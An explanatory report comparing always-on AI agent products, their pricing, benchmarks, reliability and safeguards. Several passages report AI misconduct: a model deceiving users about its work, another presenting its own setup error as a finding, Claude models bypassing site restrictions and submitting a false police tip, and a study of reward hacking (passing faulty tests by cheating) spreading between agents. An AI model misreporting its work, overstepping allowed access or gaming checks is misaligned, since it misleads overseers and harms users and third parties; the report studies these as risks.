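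This makes it a problem that Duet can misjudge how urgent something is, a limit that Anthropic admits and Kanchwala reports. An unnecessary message wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but failing to send an important one can lose them a customer. A user who hears nothing all afternoon also can't tell whether nothing happened or Duet held something back as not urgent. The next morning's brief can still include the missed item, unless Duet misjudges its urgency again and leaves it out.

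Anthropic also says that Duet checks accounts every few hours instead of continuously. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026), this is because the checks count towards the same allowance as the subscriber's conversations with Claude, so more frequent checks would use it up faster. Checking every 15 minutes would mean 96 checks a day, compared with six if Duet checked every four hours. Teammates users choose the timing themselves and pay for it. Anthropic's approach is safer for people who don't want to think about credits, but worse for those whose work can't wait a few hours.

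Anthropic has reused several safeguards from its other agents. Duet never sees the user's passwords directly. A classifier, a model trained to categorize things, screens Duet's actions for steps the user didn't ask for. Another checks each message for sensitive information that Duet shouldn't pass on, which matters because Duet both reads the user's email and writes to other people. Anthropic also says Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf. Presumably the software screens every action and the user approves the ones that affect other people.

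Only Anthropic's Pro and Max subscribers in the United States can join the waiting list for Claude Duet. Anthropic's *Articles* page lists a dozen announcements between 12 November and 2 December, including new tools for video calls and code review, but no wider release of Duet. In the same three weeks, OpenAI turned Dots on by default for its largest customers and then opened it to Plus subscribers.

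### The three products in December 2026

The table gives the position in early December. That dots can make purchases comes from Fortune's December report on the release to Plus subscribers.

| | Teammates | Dots | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | People with standing jobs to hand over, mostly at work | Anyone, at work or at home | Professionals and small business owners |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 unless the user switches | GPT-6 Astra at launch | Claude Opus 5.5 |
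| Own computer | Yes, in the cloud | Yes, in the cloud | An app that works in the background |
| When it works | On schedules and triggers | Between conversations, as an always-on agent | Checks accounts every few hours |
| Apps | Plugins such as Slack, GitHub and Gmail, plus websites | More than 4,000 through plugins, plus websites | The apps the user connects |
| Agents working together | Yes, in shared projects | One personal dot for each member of a company workspace, plus specialist dots for organisations | One assistant for each user |
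| Purchases | Possible in principle through the browser | Yes, through connected accounts | Weak at errands such as booking tickets |
| Approval | Escalation rules written by the user | Custom Rules and a separate check | Asks the user, and software screens its actions |
| Price | $200 a month, with credits charged after a free period | From $20 a month, within usage limits | Part of Anthropic's Pro and Max plans, within their usual limits |
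| Availability | Individual Max subscribers, on the web, iPhone and Mac | Individual and business plans in most countries | US subscribers, by waiting list |
| Limits the company admits | Parallel agents, large files and frequent runs use more credits | Usage limits, and restrictions for some workplaces | Can misjudge urgency, doesn't check continuously, weak at personal errands |

A Max subscription also includes Perplexity's other products, and the $20 Plus subscription also includes the rest of ChatGPT, so the prices aren't directly comparable. But for someone who only wants to find out whether an always-on agent is useful to them, a dot is much cheaper.

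Perplexity designed Teammates for groups, with shared projects and conversations in Slack, but so far sells it mainly to individuals. OpenAI already offers its personal dots to whole companies, although each dot belongs to one user.

### One shared inbox in all three

Managing a shared inbox is a useful task for comparing the three products, because several people depend on it and some emails can't wait. For example, six staff at a furniture shop might all read the same orders mailbox. At 9:10 a customer writes that she has moved house and needs her table delivered to a new address. The van leaves at 11:00. Before then, somebody has to see the email, find the order, change the address, tell the warehouse and reply. None of the companies has published a test like this, so this comparison relies on their descriptions and assumes that each agent can connect to the mailbox.

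With Teammates, the owner can set an incoming email to trigger a run, which starts within minutes. The Teammate finds the order through a plugin or the shop's website, changes the address and posts a message in the warehouse's Slack channel, where staff can see what it has done and ask it questions. When the owner is away, the Teammate can still do anything that doesn't need approval.

The drawback is that a busy inbox gets expensive, even when most emails need only a standard answer. If the shop gets 60 emails a day and each run uses 15 credits, the lowest figure Perplexity gives for a light task, a month of 22 working days would use $198 worth of credits, almost twice the amount included in Max.

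A dot could probably handle the email in time too, if "always-on" means that it detects new messages within minutes. It could then text the owner for approval, which is convenient for someone who spends the morning driving the van. But if three staff members each connected a dot to the same mailbox, the customer might get three replies, or two dots might both try to change the order. To avoid this, the staff would have to agree to use only one dot for the mailbox, and its requests for approval would go to one person, even when that person is on holiday.

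In *Introducing dots*, OpenAI offers specialist dots for organisations and describes bringing them to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing a company's agents. A specialist dot that belongs to the shop rather than to a member of staff would be much closer to a Teammate, so it would be the fairer comparison for this job. A six-person shop may still prefer whatever it can set up in an afternoon.

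Duet is the least suitable for handling the changed address. The shop has 110 minutes before the van leaves. If Duet checks the mailbox every four hours and the email arrives at a random point between checks, it has about a 46% chance (110/240) of reading the email in time. If it checks every three hours, the chance rises to about 61%. Duet also has to recognise that the message is urgent, and the customer may not have mentioned the van because she doesn't know when it leaves.

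On a different day, Duet might be the most useful of the three. Say a customer complained on Friday about a scratched chair, and everyone on the staff assumed somebody else had replied. A delay of a few hours makes no difference here, but the shop needs someone to notice on Monday morning that the complaint is still waiting. A daily brief is good for that. Duet sends one by default, and a Teammate or a dot can do the same if the owner asks.

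All three would need protection against fraud, because a thief who knows about the order could send the same email and have the table delivered to a different house. The owner could require a call to the phone number on the original order before any address change, using an escalation rule for a Teammate or Custom Rules for a dot. With Duet, the owner would probably see a request for approval, but a busy owner could easily approve a change that looks sensible, so they would still have to remember the risk of fraud.

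### Other products

Several other companies offer similar agents for different users. Meta's Muse is a free consumer agent that the company plans to fund by taking a cut of transactions, which gives Meta a reason to want its users to buy things. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, heavily promoted Muse as a peer to Instagram and WhatsApp in the week before DevDay. Willison notes that Google's agent, Gemini Spark, runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash and works with Google services such as Calendar, Drive and Maps. Anthropic's Claude Tag resembles Teammates more closely than Duet does. It lets employees mention Claude in a Slack conversation and give it work, as they would a colleague. Anthropic released it to business customers on 23 June, and Quartz (2026) reports that inside Anthropic it had taken over reviewing and merging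 65% of the product team's code changes. According to Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation*, Claude Tag works through its own accounts, with separate access for each Slack channel, so a company's records distinguish its actions from those of the staff. A Teammate instead uses the plugins and permissions that its user has installed. Asana, a project management software company, introduced its own AI Teammates in 2025, before Perplexity used the name.

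### Many companies' models or one

Perplexity's main argument against OpenAI and Anthropic is that its agents can use either company's models, as well as Google's and others. It reasons that no model is best at everything and that the best one may change within months. The second point is certainly true. Claude Opus 4.6, which coordinated the work in Perplexity Computer when Computer launched in February, had four successors by the end of September. But a customer who used only Anthropic's products could also have had all four, so frequent releases are a reason to switch models often but not much of a reason to switch between companies.

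Problems with a particular model are a better argument for using several companies' models. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5, which it had launched three days earlier, and didn't restore it until 1 July. An agent that could run only on that model would have been out of action for almost three weeks. The day before OpenAI announced Dots, it said it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Users wouldn't want to rely on such a model for unsupervised work. But both companies had other models to fall back on, and OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra for Dots. Being able to use several companies' models helps most when a problem affects a whole company, for instance if it raises all its prices.

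The case for one company making both the model and the harness, the program that runs the model's tools, is that each affects the other. If the model keeps clicking the wrong button, that company can change how the harness shows it the screen, or train the next version to read such screens better. Perplexity can change its harness but has to wait for another company to change the model. It can train smaller models, such as its BrowseSafe filters, and run them alongside the main one.

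Some evidence supports this, mostly from the companies that benefit. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent, to make it faster at operating a computer. OpenAI reported that the two changes together made tasks 1.9 times faster. Perplexity can use Astra too, so it would get the part of the gain that comes from the model.

OpenAI also measured how often agents produced outcomes the user hadn't intended. OpenAI's Astra did so 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1, and additional confirmation and automated review reduced the problem further. This supports the idea that the software around a model matters too, but it doesn't show that the model and software have to come from the same company, since Perplexity could add confirmation and review to Teammates. OpenAI also designed the test, and compared Astra with Fable 5.1 rather than Opus 5.5, the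 model that runs both Duet and new Teammates.

Teammates runs every agent on Opus 5.5 by default, which doesn't really follow Perplexity's own argument for offering many models. A user who never changes the default gets neither the variety that Perplexity advertises nor a harness that the model's maker designed for it. The advantage of having many models goes to users who know enough to choose between them, and most people who want to delegate their work probably don't want to compare models.

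Being able to choose a model is useful to the users who do so. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, Opus 5.5 followed far more of the attacks it had recognised than GPT-6 Astra did. A Teammates user who is worried about that can switch to Astra. Anthropic built Duet around Opus 5.5, so a Duet user has to rely on Anthropic's safeguards. Those may well be good enough, as the tests covered the model without them.

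The default also puts Perplexity in an uncomfortable position, because its supplier, Anthropic, sells Duet to some of the same people. If a small business owner leaves Duet for Teammates, Anthropic loses some or all of the subscription revenue but recovers part of it in fees from Perplexity. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep supplying the model, which supports chief executive Aravind Srinivas's view that Perplexity needn't worry about losing access.

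Anthropic could hurt Perplexity even without cutting it off. Perplexity has to cover what Anthropic charges plus a profit, while Anthropic only has to cover the cost of running its model. If the two agents are equally efficient, Anthropic can sell the same work for less. It could also use a new model in Duet for a few weeks before letting other companies have it. Perplexity's best protection is that it can make another company's model the default. Switching would do little harm if the models are about equally good, but a lot if Opus 5.5 is clearly better at long jobs.

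Duet and a new Teammate run on the same model by default, so any difference in how they handle the furniture shop's mailbox would come mainly from the harness and the settings. The shop could compare them fairly by giving both agents copies of the same month of emails, then counting how many urgent ones each missed, how often each interrupted the owner for no good reason, and how many wrong changes each made to orders. Repeating the test with a dot and a Teammate running on GPT-6 Astra would compare Perplexity's harness with OpenAI's. It would also show whether changing the model makes more difference than changing the product.

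## How well AI agents do sustained work

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of Teammates, including the comparison suggested for the furniture shop. At least one user has commented on them. *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027* (Karo, 2026) is a review by a newsletter writer who had used Perplexity Computer almost every day for nine months. Karo gives Computer 9 out of 10 for turning research into a finished product and 7 for automation and recurring work, and writes that "Automations and Teammates work, but runs need checking".

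The review came out on 12 November, about a week after Teammates launched, which is too soon to know how a Teammate handles a job that lasts for months. The score of 7 also covers Automations, and most of Karo's nine months of use came before the current default model. By Karo's count, Computer went through three coordinating models in its first 68 days.

The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from tests of Perplexity's research agents and of the models a Teammate can run on.

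### The 85.9% score on WANDR

Cross reports a score of 85.9% on WANDR for the $21.71 research task, the most impressive number in the launch coverage. WANDR (Wide ANd Deep Research) is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed grading method. Perplexity made it, and Srinivas, the chief executive, describes it as the company's internal yardstick for research ability.

Each of its 500 tasks requires the agent to collect a large set of facts from the web, with evidence for every entry. Perplexity based the tasks on patterns in its users' real requests. GMagazine describes one that requires finding at least 70 American companies that announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. For each company, the agent must supply an authoritative page about the appointment and another about the company's listing, which makes 140 records. The median task requires more records, 245,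 across 50 entries.

WANDR has no answer key. The grading works like this:

1. The agent submits its records. Each contains an item, a web address, excerpts from the page and an answer.
2. The grader opens the page again and checks that it is usable and relevant.
3. It checks that the excerpts really appear there and support everything the task requires.
4. Each record passes or fails, and the grader combines the results into a score for the task.

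WANDR's main score is F1, as in the BrowseSafe tests, but here it combines the share of the agent's submissions that pass with the share of the task it completed. If a task requires 50 companies with one record each, and the agent submits 30 records, of which 24 pass, then 80% of its submissions passed but it completed only 48% of the task, so its F1 is 60%. Many tasks need several records per company, so WANDR has a soft score, which gives partial credit for an incomplete company, and a hard score, which gives none.

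Perplexity ran six companies' systems on all 500 tasks when it released the benchmark:

| System | Soft F1 | Hard F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 36.3% | 13.3% |
| Anthropic | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| Best of the others | 12.1% | 3.5% |

Hard scores can be low even when most records pass. If 80% of records pass independently and each company needs five passing records, only about a third of the companies will be complete (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

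Perplexity's soft score rose to 44.7% with more computing effort. Cross reports 85.9%, almost twice as high, but doesn't explain the difference. Cross also doesn't specify which score it is, so readers can't compare it with the published results. Better models could account for some of the difference, but so could a more lenient measure or a selection of easier tasks. In the original results, Perplexity scored 53.1% when the grader checked only whether the agent had retrieved suitable pages, and 36.3% when the evidence also had to support the claims.

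The score also probably wasn't achieved by Teammates. The price Cross gives with it matches that of Perplexity's Agent API for developers. A Teammate may well use some of the same search technology, but WANDR tasks are single jobs that took Perplexity's system a median of 15 minutes. An agent could do well on WANDR and still forget an instruction after six weeks.

The errors are more useful to a Teammates user than the headline score. Among Perplexity's results, 41.4% of pages missed a substantive requirement, and 57.5% of excerpts didn't support the full claim. For example, a market report could state Globex's new price and the date it took effect, but link to a real Globex page that shows only the price. A reader who didn't open the link wouldn't notice. All six systems also tended to deliver too little. A competitor missing from a report is even harder to notice than a wrong price, since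 there is no link to check.

### DRACO, and how far to trust a company's own benchmark

Perplexity's other research benchmark, DRACO, is for long written reports and is named for accuracy, completeness and objectivity. *DRACO* (2026), by researchers from Perplexity and Harvard, says the tasks come from real requests to Deep Research, the Perplexity feature that runs many searches and writes a report with sources, reworded to protect users' privacy. The 100 tasks cover ten fields and are drawn from difficult requests made in the autumn of 2025, according to Harvard's D3. Graders mark each report against a rubric, a list of specific things that a good answer must contain.

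Perplexity released the DRACO benchmark in February 2026 together with an upgrade to Deep Research, which ranked first on it, according to WrittenlyHub's *Perplexity Claims Top Accuracy for Deep Research, Open-Sources New DRACO Benchmark*. That version ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which is now several generations old. Perplexity has since moved Deep Research into Computer, according to GMagazine, so DRACO measures something close to one of the tools behind Teammates, though only one report at a time.

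Both benchmarks use requests from actual users, which are better than questions that researchers make up, and competitors can run them too because Perplexity published them. Perplexity's own product scores only 36% on WANDR, which suggests that the company didn't choose the test just to advertise.

The WANDR results are much weaker evidence that Perplexity beats its rivals. The requests come from people who had already chosen Perplexity, so they are likely to be the kind of work it does well. Perplexity has also used WANDR to develop its system, while its competitors were presumably seeing the tasks for the first time. Perplexity's agents write short programs to search, filter and remove duplicates, and GMagazine notes that this approach suits WANDR's tasks particularly well. The approach might help much less with answering customers' emails, for example.

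An August 2026 test by OpenRouter, which sells developers access to many companies' models, partly supports Perplexity. It compared four search providers on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that involve filling in tables with facts from the web. The best combination was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search, which scored 84.0% for individual items. But the test used Perplexity's search with another company's model rather than Teammates, and someone would still have to find the items that were wrong or missing.

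### Epoch AI's test on its own employees' work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and holds the models to the standard it expects of employees. In the first round, in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). It published a second round with newer models on 17 November.

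People grade the models' work by hand against a rubric, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task.

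A model that meets 65% of the rubric saves less than 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier items, and that a person still has to find and fix each mistake. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models, when its own setting had caused them. Someone who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and the report might still have looked professional.

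The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depends on judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, while a human designer made a simple one. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that agents may be unreliable reviewers of their own work.

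Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Many firms would be happy with a contractor's work, so a model that fails Epoch's standard for employees can still be useful.

Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the headline result look worse than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered leaves the ones they fail. The tasks are also few and come from one research organisation. Much of a Teammate's work would be simpler, such as sorting bug reports, which is closer to the defined work that models do well. Deciding whether to match Globex's price cut is closer to the open-ended work they do badly.

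The 17-point gap is surprising because GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Another test puts them in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers 206 tasks from fields including law, finance and chip design, and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall despite poor results in software engineering. These differing results give some support to Perplexity's argument for offering several companies' models, and they make a general ranking a poor guide to which one a user should pick. Opus 5.5, the default for new Teammates, shared first place on Epoch's index in October, but the index didn't predict which of the November leaders would do Epoch's own work better.

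### How small errors add up

An agent can be very reliable at each step and still fail most long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the agent has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing the job correctly.

If a check catches four in five errors and the agent corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%. The chance of a correct result after 100 steps then rises to about 82% (0.998^100).

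| Steps in the job | Chance of no errors without a check | Chance with a check that catches four in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% |

Ordinary jobs can take 100 steps. Collecting prices from one website through a browser can take a dozen, so doing this for eight websites can take about 100. With the check, a 500-step job is about as likely to succeed as a 100-step job without it. An agent with no check would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time to have a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error.

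Real errors are rarely independent, though, and some are concentrated in particular jobs. An agent might get every step right in the nine jobs out of ten that contain nothing difficult, but get one step in ten wrong in the rest, which involve a kind of price table the model often misreads. Its average error rate would still be 1%, but about 90% of its jobs would succeed instead of 37%. If one of the owner's competitors uses that kind of table, however, the same report is likely to be wrong every Monday, and running it again won't help.

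Errors can also cause more errors, because they stay in the agent's record and later steps build on them. An agent that gets 99% of steps right in short tests might therefore get a smaller share right near the end of a long job.

The check isn't independent either if the same model does both the work and the checking. If the check catches only half the errors instead of four in five, the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly falls from 82% to 61%. A check is also no use if the agent finds a way to cheat it.

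In other ways the calculation is too pessimistic, because many errors do no lasting harm. An agent that clicks the wrong link can usually detect the mistake and go back.

For a recurring job, the number of bad results may matter more than the chance of a perfect record. A weekly report that is right 95% of the time has only about a 7% chance of going a whole year without an error, but on average it is wrong just two or three times a year. The owner of a small firm might accept that if none of the errors leads to an expensive decision. These figures assume that no wrong price gets into the Teammate's memory and carries over from week to week.

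### Longer jobs and longer projects

In OpenAI's published results for OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If GPT-6 Astra were given five such tasks and the results were independent, it would complete all five only about 20% of the time.

AA-Briefcase, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is closer to an office project. Its tasks contain material from several weeks of work, including thousands of Slack messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the requirements. The test shows how hard it is for an agent to make sense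 of a project with a long history, which is what a Teammate would face after a few months. It doesn't measure how an agent performs over weeks of its own work, since the material is ready when the agent starts.

The scoring behind the 3% figure is also very strict. A report that meets 19 of 20 requirements counts as a failure, though its owner might fix the remaining problem in five minutes.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's, and count a project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of the projects, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. The best agent automated 2.5% when the index was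 first released. Many of the projects involve drawings, video or 3D models, so the index probably understates how well an agent would do at sorting emails or writing a market report.

Fable 5 has had two successors since then, and the scores from the summer may already be too low. Part of the recent progress seems to come from agents breaking down less often mid-job. In *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, Sobel (2026) compared the two versions on 26 difficult coding tasks. The success rate rose from 53% to 71%, and failures partway through a run nearly disappeared. If every task had 100 independent steps, the error rate per step would have to fall from about 0.63% to 0.34% to produce that improvement. A modest change in reliability at each step can therefore make a large difference to the finished work. However, the 18-point gain amounts to only about five tasks, and Sobel's employer, Snorkel AI, sells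 data and testing services to AI developers.

AI agents have already done some very long jobs well. In September 2026, agents took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, according to *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026). In November, Anthropic's newest AI produced a machine-checkable proof in 30 hours, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). People had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but turning the proof into code was still an enormous task.

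Mathematical work can be checked unusually well because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. An agent can therefore make thousands of mistakes and still finish with a correct proof. The on-call Teammate has a similar but weaker check when it runs a test payment through the old and new code. A Teammate that tracks Acme and Globex can recheck a price against the page, but no program can check whether a new hire at Globex is important enough to mention.

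## Permissions, human review and the conduct of unattended agents

The safety of a Teammate depends on what it can access and when it must ask a person for approval, as well as on how often it is right. A wrong price in a market report does little harm if the agent can only write reports, but it does much more if the agent can also change the firm's own prices or email its customers.

### What each safeguard protects against

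Sugue and Cross report the safeguards in the left-hand column below. The other columns follow from how each one works.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions inherited from plugins and projects | Use of accounts and files that nobody connected | Misuse of the ones the user did connect |
| A separate computer, browser session and cookies for each Teammate | One Teammate using another's logins | Mistakes that travel in messages and shared files |
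| Encrypted credentials | Theft of stored passwords | Harmful actions after logging in |
| A chat that only the owner can write in | Other people redirecting the work there | Requests from colleagues in Slack |
| The user's power to redirect a Teammate or take over its desktop | A job going wrong while someone watches | Anything that happens overnight |
| Review of finished work | A bad report or code change taking effect | Steps the Teammate took along the way |

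Inherited permissions can be broader than the job requires. Suppose the owner of the furniture shop connects the orders mailbox, approves permission to read and send email, and writes a brief telling the Teammate only to draft replies. The Teammate can still send email, so the drafts stay unsent only if the model follows the brief. A permission to read and draft but not send would prevent sending even if the model misread the brief. If the email service doesn't offer one, the owner could forward customers' emails to a separate account and connect only that. The Teammate could still send messages from that account, but it couldn't read other mail, such as bank statements.

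Project permissions still apply inside a shared project. Slack is harder to control, because colleagues can work with a Teammate in the channels it monitors. If the owner has connected a payroll spreadsheet, an employee could ask in the channel for a figure they aren't supposed to see. The launch reports don't explain whether a Teammate checks what the person asking is allowed to read. A cautious owner would connect a Teammate in a busy channel only to material that everyone there can already open.

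The separate computers are a clear improvement on Comet, whose agent works in the browser where the user is already logged in. Each Teammate keeps its own cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning or logged-in visitor. The Teammate that reads competitors' websites therefore can't open the shop's bank account just because the bookkeeping Teammate has logged in to it, so an attack hidden on a competitor's page could steal less. Cross also mentions a sandbox that limits access to the user's own machine, but it applies only when parts of the system run locally.

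Sugue reports that Perplexity encrypts saved credentials and enters them securely, which may mean that the model never sees the password, though an agent that has logged in can still do damage without it. 1Password, a password manager company, is working with Perplexity on a system that keeps credentials away from models and prompts, but it doesn't describe this as part of Teammates.

Taking over the desktop is useful when a Teammate gets stuck on a website or starts filling in the wrong form. But if it emails 40 customers at three in the morning, an owner who reads the thread at eight can't recall those emails and can only stop it from sending more.

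### Which actions need approval

The launch reports answer this for some actions only:

| Action | What the reports indicate |
|---|---|
| Connecting a service such as Gmail | The user approves the requested permissions |
| Breaking up a goal and starting sub-agents | The Teammate does it without asking |
| Watching a channel or code repository | The Teammate does it once the user has told it to |
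| Delivering a report, code change or configuration change | The user reviews the result |
| Sending an email, submitting a form, buying or deleting something | No default reported, though an escalation rule can require approval |

The last row contains the actions most likely to cause harm. Begeek reports that Teammates alert the user when a decision needs a person, but that doesn't establish which decisions do. Perplexity promises on a help page that Comet's agent "always checks with you before performing important or sensitive actions". Comet is a different product, however, and a person or model must still judge which actions are important or sensitive.

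Teammates probably asks for approval before some actions by default, since it is built on Computer, whose most common reason for pausing was to get approval. Owners can partly check this by asking a new Teammate to email a second address of their own. If the email arrives without a request for approval, they know to write a stricter rule. A request is reassuring, but the Teammate may not ask every time.

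Reviewing finished work is a better safeguard for some tasks than for others. An engineer can reject a harmful pull request before it changes anything. But a Teammate doing market research may already have submitted an enquiry form or registered for a trade catalogue by the time the owner sees its report, and rejecting the report doesn't undo those actions.

### Training and deletion

According to Cross, Perplexity uses queries from its Free, Pro and Max plans to improve its models unless the user opts out, and keeps deleted conversations for 30 days. It doesn't train on data from enterprise accounts, and it keeps their uploaded files for a shorter time. The Agent API for developers has the strictest terms: Perplexity deletes prompts and responses immediately after processing. This is a news site's summary of the policy, so anyone with confidential work should check the current policy and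 their account settings first.

Perplexity's help page about Comet supports part of this. The company promises there that it never logs enterprise traffic or trains on it, and that its contracts prevent outside AI suppliers from retaining the data Comet sends them. But Teammates, Perplexity's most ambitious work product, is mainly for individual Max subscribers. Their consumer terms give them less protection by default than business customers who don't have Teammates.

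Users also share other people's information with a Teammate. If the furniture shop's owner connects the orders mailbox, the Teammate reads customers' names, addresses and complaints. Cross refers to training on "user queries", which may or may not include emails and files that an agent opens. It makes sense to opt out before connecting anything, since opting out later may not undo training that has already happened. Even after a user opts out, Perplexity has to send text to whichever company's model the Teammate is using.

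Deleting data is also less convenient than with a search engine. A Teammate's thread can contain months of instructions and corrections, so its owner has good reason to keep it. If the owner deletes the thread, some of the same facts may remain in the project's memory and files.

### What Claude models did on real websites

Permissions and approvals matter most if agents sometimes do things their users would have refused. There is good evidence that they do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude did the following:

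- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
- worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

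On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to the police with a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Its job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police said that nobody informed them for months (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). The model's instructions made such an accident fairly likely, but a person given the same job would probably have stopped on seeing that the task involved a murder investigation.

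None of this involved Teammates, and Haiku 4.5 isn't their default model. The cases came from tests and internal use, so they don't show how often a paying customer's agent would do something similar. A company that examines its models closely and publishes the results will also look worse than one that doesn't.

The cases point to a gap in Teammates' safeguards. Plugin permissions limit what an agent can do in connected accounts, but filling in a public form requires only a browser. If Globex shows its trade prices only to registered retailers, a Teammate told to get those prices might register under a made-up business name, and no plugin permission would stop it. The owner could instruct it to stop and report any page that requires registration or payment. But in Anthropic's examples Claude also worked around restrictions, so a written instruction offers less protection than a browser that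 can't submit forms.

### How cheating spread between agents

One agent's bad decision can also affect the agents it works with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and analysis in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

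The experiments worked like this:

1. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail.
2. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the test, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task as specified.
3. In the team experiments, the agent could open a file with its teammates' earlier solutions. In most of these, the file also showed whether the system had accepted each one.
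4. The agent submitted its work. It had cheated if it passed the faulty test by breaking the rules, for instance with code that simply returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance as permission and also learn how to cheat from the teammate's code.

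Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected or accepted code cheated themselves. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the system hadn't labelled the cheat, compared with 82% when the system had accepted it.

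Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't become a permanent habit.

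All the figures so far come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for about four in five of the agents. Other models behaved differently:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because one sentence in the team instructions told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents with an empty team file and no such sentence.

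Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### What this means for a team of Teammates

The Opus 5.5 result is good news for Perplexity. Sub-agents use their Teammate's model by default, so the whole team would probably behave well on this kind of problem, but a weakness in the model could also affect the whole team. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

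The protection may also disappear if the model changes. If a Teammate's scheduled runs still use Luna, the August default for Computer's automations, the model that cheated most in the table could be doing the overnight work. A user may switch to GPT-6 Astra because it resists hidden instructions better, but the Vaid study didn't test that model.

A cheat could spread between Teammates through their messages or their project's shared files and memory. For example, a project might have a rule that a market report is finished when every price has a link. An agent that can't find Globex's price might copy an old figure and link to the home page. If the report passes, another agent may treat that as the normal way to fill a gap.

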